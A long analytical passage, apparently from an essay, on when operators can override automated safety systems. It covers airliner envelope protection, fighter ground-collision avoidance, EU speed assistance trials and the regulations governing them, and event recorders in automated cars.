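Airbus divides authority differently on its fly-by-wire airliners, in which the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers that move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers won't carry out a command that would stall the aircraft, bank it beyond about 67° or put more than 2.5 g on the structure. Pilots can't override this envelope protection with the sidestick, just as a hard limit on an infusion pump can't be overridden from the pump's own controls, although some failures switch the computers to modes with fewer protections. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, use something closer to a soft limit. The controls get heavier, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limit.

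The case for Airbus's approach is strongest in an emergency that leaves too little time for precise flying. A pilot about to hit a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the most lift the wing can produce. Without the protection, the same pull could stall the aircraft, so the pilot has to judge how far to go. Defenders of Boeing's approach reply that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that overstressing an aircraft is better than flying it into the ground. They can add that a hard limit is unreliable when the data it depends on are wrong.

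MCAS doesn't fit the philosophy usually credited to Boeing, which is to give pilots final authority. It disabled the pilots' simplest way of blocking nose-down trim and could activate repeatedly, adding more trim each time. The crashes are therefore poor evidence against that philosophy.

Qantas Flight 72 is a better test of Airbus's approach. On 7 October 2008 the aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in its data (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *In-flight upset*, 2011). Two minutes later the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and a milder one followed nearly three minutes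 later (FlightGlobal).

The other two units were working correctly, according to an ATSB interim report, so having three sources of data was not enough to prevent the pitch-down. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the ATSB as saying that the algorithm the computers used to filter the data could not handle multiple spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. QF72 was the only known case of this flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340.

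For comparison, KNKT put the MAX fleet's total at roughly 500,000 flight hours when Flight 610 crashed. That is probably too high, because it assumes 2,000 hours per aircraft and the one that crashed had flown only 895. Even with that figure, one MCAS crash in 500,000 hours is a rate 56 times that of the Airbus upset, which killed nobody. The comparison covers only one flaw in Airbus's envelope protection and leaves out any stalls that the protection has prevented, which are much harder to count.

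The ability to overrule the computers probably would not have helped the Qantas 72 pilots much, at least during the first and worst pitch-down. The command that caused it lasted less than two seconds, while Boeing's analysis allowed pilots three seconds to respond to a failure. Preventing a repeat required correcting the algorithm, which Airbus did.

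## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot black out, and at night a pilot can lose track of which way is up. These crashes, known as controlled flight into terrain, account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014, prevents such crashes by taking control for a few seconds. A pilot can override the system by cancelling the manoeuvre.

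Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force tried six different manual warning systems in the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, an engineer on the programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when the pilot already has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. Warnings also cannot help an unconscious pilot.

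### Predicting the recovery

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that locates the aircraft on a stored digital terrain map and scans an area ahead. The area is usually fan-shaped and bends in the direction of a turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile.

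The software also keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started immediately. The recovery is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. If any part of the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the flight control system flies the recovery. This lets the system wait until there is almost no room left to recover. A simpler design that acted whenever the aircraft's current path met the ground would often intervene needlessly, because a fighter flying low through mountains points at a hill much of the time.

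The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. A pilot who has blacked out may not be ready to take over, since the whole episode lasts about 28 seconds, according to research cited by Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*. But the system can intervene again. In one test flight, it made another pull-up about a second after the first, when another peak came into the scan.

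### Why avoiding nuisance ranks above avoiding the ground

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for the system, in order of precedence. It must not cause an accident, it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. If a recovery might violate either of the first two, the system becomes inactive.

Ranking crash prevention last can make sense for Auto GCAS because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 99% of crashes when it is on, but interrupts so often that pilots leave it off for 10% of their flying. Another would prevent 95%, and pilots always leave it on. If the risk is the same throughout, the first design prevents about 89% of crashes overall and the second prevents 95%.

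To find out what pilots regard as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had acted sooner or later than intended. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these tests produced a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

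The usual figure is 1.5 seconds. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a former flight test engineer who flew in the test aircraft's back seat, describes it as the time before the aircraft would hit the ground. That can't be right for steep dives, because a pull-up takes too much height. At constant speed $V$, a pull-up of $n$ g from a dive angle $\gamma$ loses about

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1},$$

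where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 60° dive at 400 knots, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is about 880 feet up, and a 5 g pull-up needs about 1,670. The figure makes more sense as the length of the nuisance budget, counted back from the last possible recovery. The table works this out for 400 knots over flat ground, ignoring the time it takes to roll level and build up g.

| Dive angle | Lowest height for a successful 5 g pull-up | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
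|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 ft | 230 ft |
| 30° | 470 ft | 970 ft |
| 60° | 1,670 ft | 2,550 ft |

An automatic recovery that starts between the two heights saves the aircraft without annoying the pilot. Earlier efforts defined nuisance by height above the ground, and the table shows why that fails. A system that always acted at 1,000 feet would be far too early in the shallow dive and too late in the steep one. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path must also fit within the budget.

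Altunkaya and Özkol use a stricter definition. For them, a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", which means that the aircraft's closest approach to the terrain exactly equals a chosen buffer,

$$\min_t \left|h_{\text{aircraft}}(t)-h_{\text{terrain}}(t)\right| = h_{\text{buffer}},$$

and that at least one control stays at its permitted maximum until then. A gentle recovery fails this test even if it works, because the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder. Their own design, which does without trajectory prediction, recovered from 849 of 850 simulated dives.

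### The 0.3-second override

In autumn 1998, an American and Swedish team tested Auto GCAS on a modified F-16, flying more than 350 manoeuvres in 29 flights. Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so at first they could override the system at any time.

The team changed its mind after the tests. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. In some recoveries, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet because of an override lasting 0.3 seconds. This is plausible at the speeds involved. In one demonstration the aircraft was 55° nose-down at 530 knots, so it was losing roughly 730 feet per second. It would lose about 220 feet during a 0.3-second delay, and the autopilot would then have to undo the effect of the pilot's input.

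The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. Pilots could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

This arrangement kept the complete override and removed most of the partial ones. A disoriented pilot can easily move the stick the wrong way, but is much less likely to press a separate switch by accident. The lock-out does prevent the pilot from steering around a peak while the system pulls up, which would be a useful option, but few pilots could do that better than the autopilot with a second or two left.

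The F-16s now in service seem to have kept much of this. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has a pilot override, and a student who blacked out over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and added g, so pilots can evidently still pull harder. Griffin and colleagues write that the software flying the recovery must "at times cancel out pilot inputs", which fits a lock-out of roll and yaw, but they don't specify which inputs it cancels. The F-35 received the system in 2019, but Lockheed Martin's account gives fielding plans without describing the pilot's controls, so it is unclear whether the F-35 has the same lock-out.

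### What test pilots wanted from it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about their trust in Auto GCAS. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots. They also valued the system's reliability, which they had seen in tests, and a recovery that resembled what they had learned to fly. They liked that they could anticipate an activation by watching two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other.

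The chevrons also show a pilot how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly more aggressively, or come to rely on the system as a combat tool. That would be misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. If pilots took more risks because they had Auto GCAS, it would make more saves, so someone who only counted saves could miss the misuse.

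The findings fit earlier research on trust, but they come from interviews with test pilots, who had far more experience with the system than ordinary squadron pilots would. Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had also helped to develop Auto GCAS. He later said in AOPA's *automation saves another pilot* that pilots' opinions had completely reversed within weeks of the system's introduction. Records of how often squadron pilots switch it off would test this claim better.

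### Twelve aircraft saved, and an unknown number of nuisance activations

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count comes with a date, the number of recoveries that pilots cancelled, the number they considered unnecessary, or the hours they flew with the system off.

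Those figures matter because real saves are rare. By 2019 the system had saved seven aircraft in about four and a half years. About 600 F-16s had it, and if each flew 300 hours a year, the rate Griffin and colleagues assume for older F-16s, the fleet flew 180,000 hours a year. That would be about one save per 115,000 hours. Even one nuisance activation per 10,000 hours would mean about 12 for every save.

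Some evidence suggests that nuisance activations are rare. During the back-seat demonstration, the test pilot flew over ridges and power lines at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots without triggering one. But this was a single flight by an expert along a planned route. The services at least seem satisfied, since Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

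### Counting nuisance activations before anyone can override them

Private flying has far more fatal accidents than airline flying, and a system like Auto GCAS might prevent about a quarter of them. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated a NASA version for the Cessna 172, a popular light aircraft, on behalf of the FAA. They tested separately whether the system prevents crashes and whether it interrupts safe flights.

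The first test simulated 64,493 flights over southern California, with random positions, speeds, bank angles and winds. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and another took over when the system triggered a recovery. The system activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%. Failures were more common in the mountains and near stalling speed. The simulation had no human pilot, so it could not test the effect of an override.

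For the second test, the researchers used position reports that Cessna 172s had transmitted near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They reconstructed missing details, such as bank angle, and ran the flights through the software to see when it would have taken control. None of the flights had ended in a collision, so the researchers could treat nearly every activation as unnecessary.

The researchers had a record of the pilots' actions and could compute the automatic command, which override logs often lack. The same method would work for any controller with recorded inputs, and it doesn't require operators to experience nuisance activations first.

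The software would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, about twice an hour, and at least once on 34% of flights. Most activations happened near runways, especially when pilots were practising repeated landings. The system already suppressed activations within rectangles around known runways. In the March data, turning this suppression off nearly doubled activations, from 1,819 to 3,482.

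Auto GCAS on an F-16 goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. Recognising a landing is more complicated in a Cessna 172, because its wheels are usually fixed and the software has to infer from the aircraft's position that the pilot means to land.

The rate of two per hour is approximate. Some activations came from errors in the position data, and the reconstruction ignored wind. Hook and colleagues also judged several activations warranted because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway, but the pilot, who was close to the ground on purpose, might have considered them unwarranted. A replayed flight also continues unchanged after an activation, whereas a real recovery would have changed the rest of the flight and perhaps prevented or caused later activations.

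Even so, the error would have to be enormous to make this version acceptable. Hook and colleagues conclude that it tends to provide high protection but also cause many nuisance activations, and they suggest giving up some protection. Most activations in the simulations left a comfortable gap above the terrain, so the system could probably wait longer before activating in many cases.

### When pilots don't follow a collision warning

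A replay can't show how pilots would react to an activation. Older evidence comes from TCAS II, a system that warns airliner crews of a possible mid-air collision. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 questionnaire in which pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of these commands.

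Pilots gave some sensible reasons for departing from TCAS's commands. They could see the other aircraft or knew its intentions from the radio, and TCAS had no access to either. But their judgement was not always better. In a simulator study of parallel approaches, participants departed from a modified TCAS's commands on 40% of approaches, and the aircraft came too close more often when they did.

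The 24.7% figure is old and self-reported, and it doesn't show how many of those decisions were correct. It also can't be used to predict how often pilots would cancel an automatic recovery. Pilots can defeat TCAS by doing nothing, but they have to act within seconds to stop Auto GCAS. The same amount of distrust would therefore produce fewer overrides of Auto GCAS, so a low override rate would be weak evidence that pilots agreed with it.

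Pritchett and Hansman suggest showing pilots the criteria behind an alert. In their experiment, displaying the criteria brought people's reactions closer to the timing of some automatic alerts. But none of the 12 participants were airline pilots, and the best criteria may be too complicated to grasp in a few seconds.

### Would it work on airliners?

Don Bateman, an engineer at the avionics company Honeywell, proposed automatic recovery for airliners in a talk reported by AeroSafety World (2008). His examples included crashes near Kuala Lumpur, Bahrain and Sochi in which warnings sounded but the crew failed to respond or responded wrongly. In computer re-creations, an automatic pull-up saved the aircraft in all three, even though at Sochi it began only five seconds before impact. Honeywell also tested a prototype on an Airbus A319, flying the aircraft towards a mountain three times.

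Boeing told Aviation Today in 2018 that it had found no customer interest in such systems and no economic or safety benefit from them. It also said that retraining pilots would be expensive and that its philosophy was to leave the pilot in full control during these manoeuvres. A source at Airbus told the publication the technology was harder to adapt than its supporters claimed.

Boeing's claim that there is no safety benefit is hard to accept, given the accidents Bateman described. Cost is a more serious objection, because existing warnings prevent many such crashes and an airline would be paying to prevent the few that remain. Re-creating known crashes also doesn't show how often the system would interrupt a safe flight, and an unnecessary pull-up could injure passengers who aren't wearing seat belts. After MCAS and Qantas Flight 72, a manufacturer would have to show that a bad sensor couldn't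 trigger an unnecessary pull-up.

Bateman's target was fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 million flights without an unwanted activation, by the $3/n$ rule. Airlines could collect much of that evidence by replaying recorded flights, as Hook and colleagues did for the Cessna. Their software averaged 0.8 activations per flight, about 800,000 times Bateman's target, but the Cessna spent much more of its time practising landings than airliners do.

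The disable switch would remain a problem because pilots sometimes ignore a ground warning they are convinced is false, and such a pilot could also switch off the recovery. Bateman thought early versions needed the switch because pilots would rightly distrust an unproven system. He expected later versions to drop it after millions of trouble-free flights, but Boeing's insistence on full pilot control would rule that out.

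## Speed assistance in cars: overrides by the drivers it is meant to restrain

Drivers who override a speed limiter often want to do what it is meant to prevent, whereas fighter pilots who override Auto GCAS want to miss the ground as much as its engineers do and usually disagree only about timing. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit and then warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. It has been compulsory on all new vehicles sold in the EU since July 2024, according to *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026).

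### From speed sign to accelerator pedal

The car finds the speed limit with a camera that reads road signs, a satellite position and a digital map, or both. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, requires the car to display the limit and either warn the driver or control the speed. The warning can be a flashing display with a sound, a flashing display with a stiffer or vibrating accelerator pedal, or a stiffer pedal alone.

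A driver can override most of these warnings by doing nothing. The sound starts three seconds after the car reaches 130% of the limit, or up to six seconds after it exceeds the limit by less, and has to stop within five seconds so that it doesn't annoy people. It doesn't have to sound again until something changes, such as the speed dropping below the limit or the limit dropping. Someone who settles at 20 km/h over the limit may therefore hear only one short warning.

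Drivers can also switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on each time they start the car. Some cars have a button that mutes one warning. With every permitted design, the driver is "always in full control of the driving speed", as the European Commission puts it.

### The British trials

The best public data on how people override speed assistance come from trials that the British government funded in the 2000s. The trials used voluntary intelligent speed adaptation (ISA), which acts on the car's controls but lets the driver opt out. *Final Report* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes this from advisory ISA, which only informs the driver, and mandatory ISA, which the driver cannot override.

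Researchers converted 20 Skoda Fabia estates, each with a map of speed limits. When the car came within 10% of the limit, a computer worked out how much throttle would hold it at the limit, and passed the engine the smaller of that and what the driver was asking for:

$$u = \min(u_{\text{driver}},\, u_{\text{limit}}).$$

The system braked if the car was more than 2% over the limit. The pedal vibrated if the driver pressed it much harder than the limit allowed.

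Drivers could override the system by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The system resumed automatically once the speed fell below the limit, so an override didn't easily leave it switched off. A separate button turned speed control off until the car was next started, but the researchers told participants to use it only if the system had a fault.

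Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed 79 drivers, 44 men and 35 women, in four successive trials. Two were in Leeds and two in a more rural part of Leicestershire, and each area had one trial with private motorists and one with people who drove for work. Each driver had a car for six months, with the system active in all but the first and last. The cars recorded speed, speed limit and position ten times a second over 570,660 km, including 352,109 km during the four active months.

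The automatic command is easy to reconstruct from this log, because the system would have held the car near the speed limit. But the log does not record why drivers overrode the system, and it includes no video that could show whether a driver was overtaking.

| Speed limit | Over the limit, month before | Over the limit, system active | Over the limit, month after | System overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
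| 20 mph | 43% | 42% | 47% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 40% | 35% | 39% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28% | 24% | 28% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 28% | 24% | 29% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 7% | 6% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31% | 25% | 33% | 16.3% |

Across all types of road, drivers overrode the system for about 9% of the distance they drove. Roads with a 70 mph limit, mostly motorways, made up 28% of the distance driven and nearly half of the overridden distance. The figures for 20 mph roads are unreliable because those roads made up less than 1% of the distance driven.

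The low override rate on 60 mph roads is weak evidence of acceptance, because drivers had little to override there. These are mostly rural roads where bends and traffic keep speeds down. Before the system was active, drivers exceeded the limit for only 7% of the distance. Once it was active, they overrode it for a share of the distance about one-fifth as large. The ratio was about the same on 30 mph roads and about a half on 70 mph roads. The comparison is rough, since the speeding figures are averages over drivers and the override figures pool all the driving. Even so, the distance on which drivers would otherwise have sped is a better measure of their opportunity to override than total distance.

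The speed assistance system reduced speeding even though drivers could override it. On 70 mph roads, the speed that 85% of driving stayed below fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph, including distance driven with the system overridden. It rose to 76.9 mph when the researchers turned the system off, which shows that drivers' habits had not changed much.

### Who overrode it

The last column of this table combines the rates for each speed limit, weighted by how far each group drove there.

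| Drivers | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.3% | 18.3% | 11% |
| Women | 6.6% | 12.9% | 7% |
| Under 40 | 10.3% | 20.5% | 12% |
| 40 and over | 6.6% | 13.4% | 8% |
| Intended to speed | 7.8% | 20.1% | 11% |
| Did not intend to speed | 8.4% | 11.8% | 8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% | 9% |
| Fleet drivers | 5.5% | 19.6% | 9% |

Lai and colleagues classed drivers as intending to speed if they scored above the median on a questionnaire beforehand. These drivers overrode the system much more than the others on 70 mph roads, but slightly less on 30 mph roads. They seem to have overridden it where they thought speeding was acceptable. Fleet drivers did the same to a greater degree.

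Men did a larger share of their driving on 70 mph roads, but that explains less than a fifth of the gap between men and women. With only 79 drivers, a few people who overrode constantly could have shifted any of these figures.

Drivers also overrode the system more often as they gained experience. Only those who drove furthest provided data at the longest distances, which could distort the overall trend, so the researchers grouped drivers by total distance. The upward trend remained, with no common point at which it levelled off.

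Overrides climbed for four months, while drivers' satisfaction with the system dipped after the first month and then rose. Drivers also became more confident that they could disengage it. They had probably learned how easy it was to override, which may have made it more tolerable. In a process plant, an engineer would suspect that the same climb in overrides meant operators were losing patience with the controller.

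### When the driver's goal is the problem

Much of the overriding of speed assistance reflects a conflict of goals, judging by who overrode it and where. Lai and colleagues found a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". The override rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the system is well designed.

Suppose a limiter has the wrong limit in 10% of its interventions, and drivers override 80% of those and 20% of the correct ones. The override rate is 26%. If engineers eliminate four-fifths of the errors, the rate falls only to about 21%, because nearly all the remaining overrides come from drivers who know the limit and want to exceed it. These drivers may have judged the evidence perfectly well, whereas a nurse or pilot who overrides a correct action has probably judged it poorly.

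A better design could increase the override rate. For example, replacing a quiet beep with a limiter that cuts the power could reduce speeding and still produce more overrides, because a driver who wants to speed can ignore the beep but has to override the limiter. The British researchers' main measure, distance driven over the limit with and without the system, is therefore a better guide to whether the system works than the number of overrides.

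Drivers who overrode the system did not necessarily oppose it. By the end of the study, 54% of participants would have accepted it in their own car if using it was voluntary, and 56% approved of making every driver use it. People can support a general rule against speeding and still want to speed on a particular trip. Participants also became less likely to believe that speeding saves time, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good.

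Some overrides may have been warranted on safety grounds. Participants felt the system put them at greater risk when they were overtaking or in fast-moving traffic. Almost all such overrides would be unwarranted by a legal standard, but judging them on safety requires knowing the traffic conditions at the time. Duration could help identify overtaking, which could plausibly explain a ten-second override on a rural road but not a twenty-minute one on a motorway.

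The trial's only outcome measure was sudden hard braking. It occurred 19 times in about 308,000 km under the system's control, or 6.2 times per 100,000 km, and 21 times in about 211,000 km during the months without the system, or 9.9 per 100,000 km. Subtracting these from the published totals leaves 3 cases in the roughly 32,000 km that drivers spent overriding the system, or 9.5 per 100,000 km. Drivers overriding the system thus braked hard about as often as drivers without it. This is consistent with most overrides simply restoring ordinary driving, but three cases are too few to establish that, and even the difference between 6.2 and 9.9 could be due to chance.

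### When the car has the wrong limit

Drivers also have a good reason to override a system that has misread the limit. To pass the EU's test, a car must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a real drive, and at least 80% on each of three road types. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, argues that this test hides many of the errors drivers notice. In June 2026, Salisbury reported Thatcham's tests of three cars, which were scored by distance and by how often the car got the new limit right when the limit changed.

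| | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Even the worst car scored above the EU's overall threshold when measured by distance, though it got about one limit change in four wrong. The two scores can differ this much because a car usually corrects itself after a while. On a 100 km drive with 40 limit changes, a car with these scores would get about ten changes wrong and show the wrong limit for 8.7 km in total, or a little under a kilometre each time.

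The tested cars also displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. If the speed assistance is linked to adaptive cruise control, such an error could make the car brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out impossible readings, which seems an easy improvement.

Wrong readings probably can't explain most of the overriding in the British trials. If a car has the wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance, its driver has reason to override it for at most that share, and for less in practice, because a reading that is too high doesn't need overriding. The British drivers overrode their system for 16% of the distance on 70 mph roads, where limits seldom change. Their system used a map without a camera, so its errors would have been different, but it's hard to see why they would have been more likely to mislead drivers who intended to speed.

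An error can have a much longer effect when it leads the driver to switch the system off. A driver who hears a false warning in the first kilometre and turns the system off will drive the rest of the trip without it, including the parts where it would have been right. A small error rate could therefore keep the system off for much of the distance driven. Three cars are a small sample, and Thatcham's published scores don't show how drivers reacted, so nobody can yet say how common this is.

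### What manufacturers have to report

Article 4 of the EU regulation makes manufacturers report on how drivers use the system. They have to supply three things:

- the ratio of time or distance with the system switched on to that with it off, separately for sound warnings, vibrating warnings, pedal feedback and speed control
- the ratio of time or distance with the limit observed to that with it overridden
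- the average time from switch-on until the driver switches it off

The authorities that approve vehicles combine these figures and pass them to the Commission. The first set was due on 7 July 2024, with further sets due at least every six months for two years.

This law is rare in requiring data on how much drivers leave the system switched off as well as on overrides, and a regulator needs both. In an invented example, drivers leave a beeping system on for 50% of the distance and keep to the limit for 90% of that, while drivers with a stiff-pedal system leave it on for 90% of the distance and keep to the limit for 80% of that. Drivers keep to the limit more while the beeping system is on, but they cover only 45% of the total distance with the system on and within the limit, compared with 72% for the stiff pedal. Article 4 requires a breakdown by type of feedback only for the on-off ratio,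 so the Commission may not be able to do this calculation for each design.

The average time drivers take to switch the system off could show why they do it. An average of a few seconds probably means they do it out of habit before setting off, while twenty minutes may mean that something during the drive, such as a false warning, provoked them. But an average can mix the two, so a count of switch-offs in the first minute would be more useful.

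"Overridden" also needs a precise definition. On 30 mph roads in the British trials, drivers overrode the system for 8% of the distance but exceeded the limit for 35% of it. Even without an override, the system's tolerance let the car go slightly over the limit on flat roads and downhill. A manufacturer could report from the same drives that drivers kept to the limit for 92% of the distance, by counting only overrides, or for 65%, by counting all speeding.

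Comparisons between designs would face other problems. Manufacturers can collect the data from test fleets or from customers who consent, and people who speed a lot may be less likely to consent. A design may also look better because the cars that use it read signs more accurately or have a switch that is harder to find. Manufacturers measure compliance against the limit the car detected, so if the car reads 30 on a 50 road, a driver legally doing 50 counts as overriding it.

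### What the privacy rules keep out

The system may not continuously record, keep or transmit data about specific speeding incidents unless it needs the data to work or another vehicle rule requires the data, as with the recorders that store data around a crash. The information for the Commission must also be generic and not linked to any vehicle or driver.

Unlike a nurse's override, which is part of the job, a driver's may be evidence of an offence. If police or insurers could read the log, many drivers would switch the system off, so the privacy rule probably also helps keep the system in use. But it means the reports can't show where an override happened, the posted limit or the car's speed. An analyst therefore can't use them to repeat the British comparison of road types, or to distinguish overrides prompted by a wrong limit from deliberate speeding.

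The car could recover some of this information by keeping only two running totals, one for overrides in the ten seconds after a change of limit and one for all others. If wrong readings caused most overrides, they should cluster soon after changes. The totals would resemble the ratios that Article 4 already requires and would not identify any single incident.

The regulation called for an assessment of the different kinds of feedback by 31 December 2025, but it's unclear whether the Commission completed one. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, requires the Commission to carry out a wider evaluation by 7 July 2027, including the accuracy and error rate of speed assistance in real driving.

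Stricter rules may come anyway. *Pípanie bola len predohra* (Petrík, 2026), a Slovak newspaper article from July, reported that the Commission was said to be considering a speed assistant that could reduce engine power. The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) gave a similar account. The Article 4 data would be useful evidence for or against such a plan, which is a good reason to publish them.

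### Taking the override away

Some vehicles already have limiters that the driver can't freely override. On new London buses, the driver can't accelerate past the mapped limit. In the United States, Virginia and Washington State passed laws in 2025 that put speed limiters in the cars of some drivers with serious speeding records.

The case for removing the override is strongest for drivers whose wish to speed is the hazard, such as those a court has already punished for speeding. The British results support this, since on fast roads the drivers who most intended to speed used the override most. But a court-ordered limiter works only in the car that has it, so a driver can get around the order by borrowing another car, and the limiter's log will not record this.

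Buses are easier to limit than cars in some ways. They follow fixed routes, so the operator can check the mapped limit on every street in advance, and passengers gain little from a driver who speeds. But a wrong limit is more serious without an override, because a bus held to 20 mph on a 40 mph road can't go any faster. Operators also can't use override counts to find these errors, so drivers need another way to report them.

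Carsten and colleagues saw overtaking as the manoeuvre most likely to become a problem with mandatory ISA, and studied it in a driving simulator. A driver who has misjudged a gap may need to accelerate to get clear. One compromise would be to allow drivers a few short overrides each month. That would cover an emergency but not speeding on a daily motorway commute, and a driver who kept using up the allowance would be easy to identify.

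Some new functions help drivers exceed the speed limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a road safety group, asked the EU to reject two speed-related functions in Tesla's supervised driving system, including a speed offset that it says breaks UN and EU rules. An offset lets a driver set the car once to travel a fixed amount above the limit. The car then applies that setting automatically, so the driver can exceed the limit all day without overriding anything.

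## Recorders that the law requires in automated cars and machines

The law requires cars that drive themselves to make a time-stamped entry when the driver takes control, whereas EU rules largely bar a speed assistant from storing a driver's individual speeding incidents. The recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), is compulsory under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car within its lane on roads that keep out pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver can do other things but must be available to take over. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. It originally limited such systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h.

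### A record of who was driving

A crash recorder, or event data recorder, stores physical measurements such as speed for a few seconds around an impact. The DSSAD stores events whether or not the car crashes, and keeps them until its storage is full. The UN rule on crash recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves out the date and time of the event, while every DSSAD entry includes both. After a crash, the crash recorder might show that the car was doing 90 km/h two seconds before the impact, while the DSSAD shows whether the driver or the automation was in control.

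Regulation 157 requires at least these entries:

| Event | What the entry distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Activation | Nothing further |
| Deactivation | Off switch; steering; accelerator while holding the wheel; brake while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand (handover request) | Planned event, such as a motorway exit; unplanned event, such as roadworks; driver unavailable; driver out of the seat or unbelted; system failure; driver braked; driver accelerated; driver used the indicator |
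| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | Nothing further |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start; end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop | Start |
| Crash | Collision detected; crash recorder triggered |
| Severe failure | Of the automation; of the vehicle |
| Lane change or deliberate lane crossing | Start; end; abandoned lane change |

The car must keep most lane entries only if they come shortly before something more serious, such as a collision. Each entry must also be traceable to the software version the car was running at the time.

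Some braking overrides appear in the log as transition demands, or handover requests. A driver who brakes while holding the wheel switches the automation off. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering itself, and it issues a transition demand. This is still an override, because the driver started it. Suppose a car records 60 transition demands in a month, 15 of them because the driver touched a pedal, and 20 deactivations that no demand preceded. A simple count would give 60 handover requests and 20 overrides, but the correct figures are 45 and 35.

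Also, none of the four listed causes of deactivation describes the most ordinary handover, in which the automation switches off during a transition demand once an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel. The list is only a minimum, so a manufacturer can add a cause for this. If a manufacturer instead recorded these handovers under steering, drivers who were responding to a transition demand would appear to have overridden the automation by choice. An analyst could still separate the two groups by checking whether a transition demand was in progress.

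Unlike most override logs, the log from these recorders shows when the automation was turned on and off, so anyone with the log can calculate the number of overrides per hour of automatic driving. The log doesn't include distance or the hours driven by hand. The automation is off by default each time the car starts, so a driver who always leaves it off generates no entries.

### When the car may resist the driver

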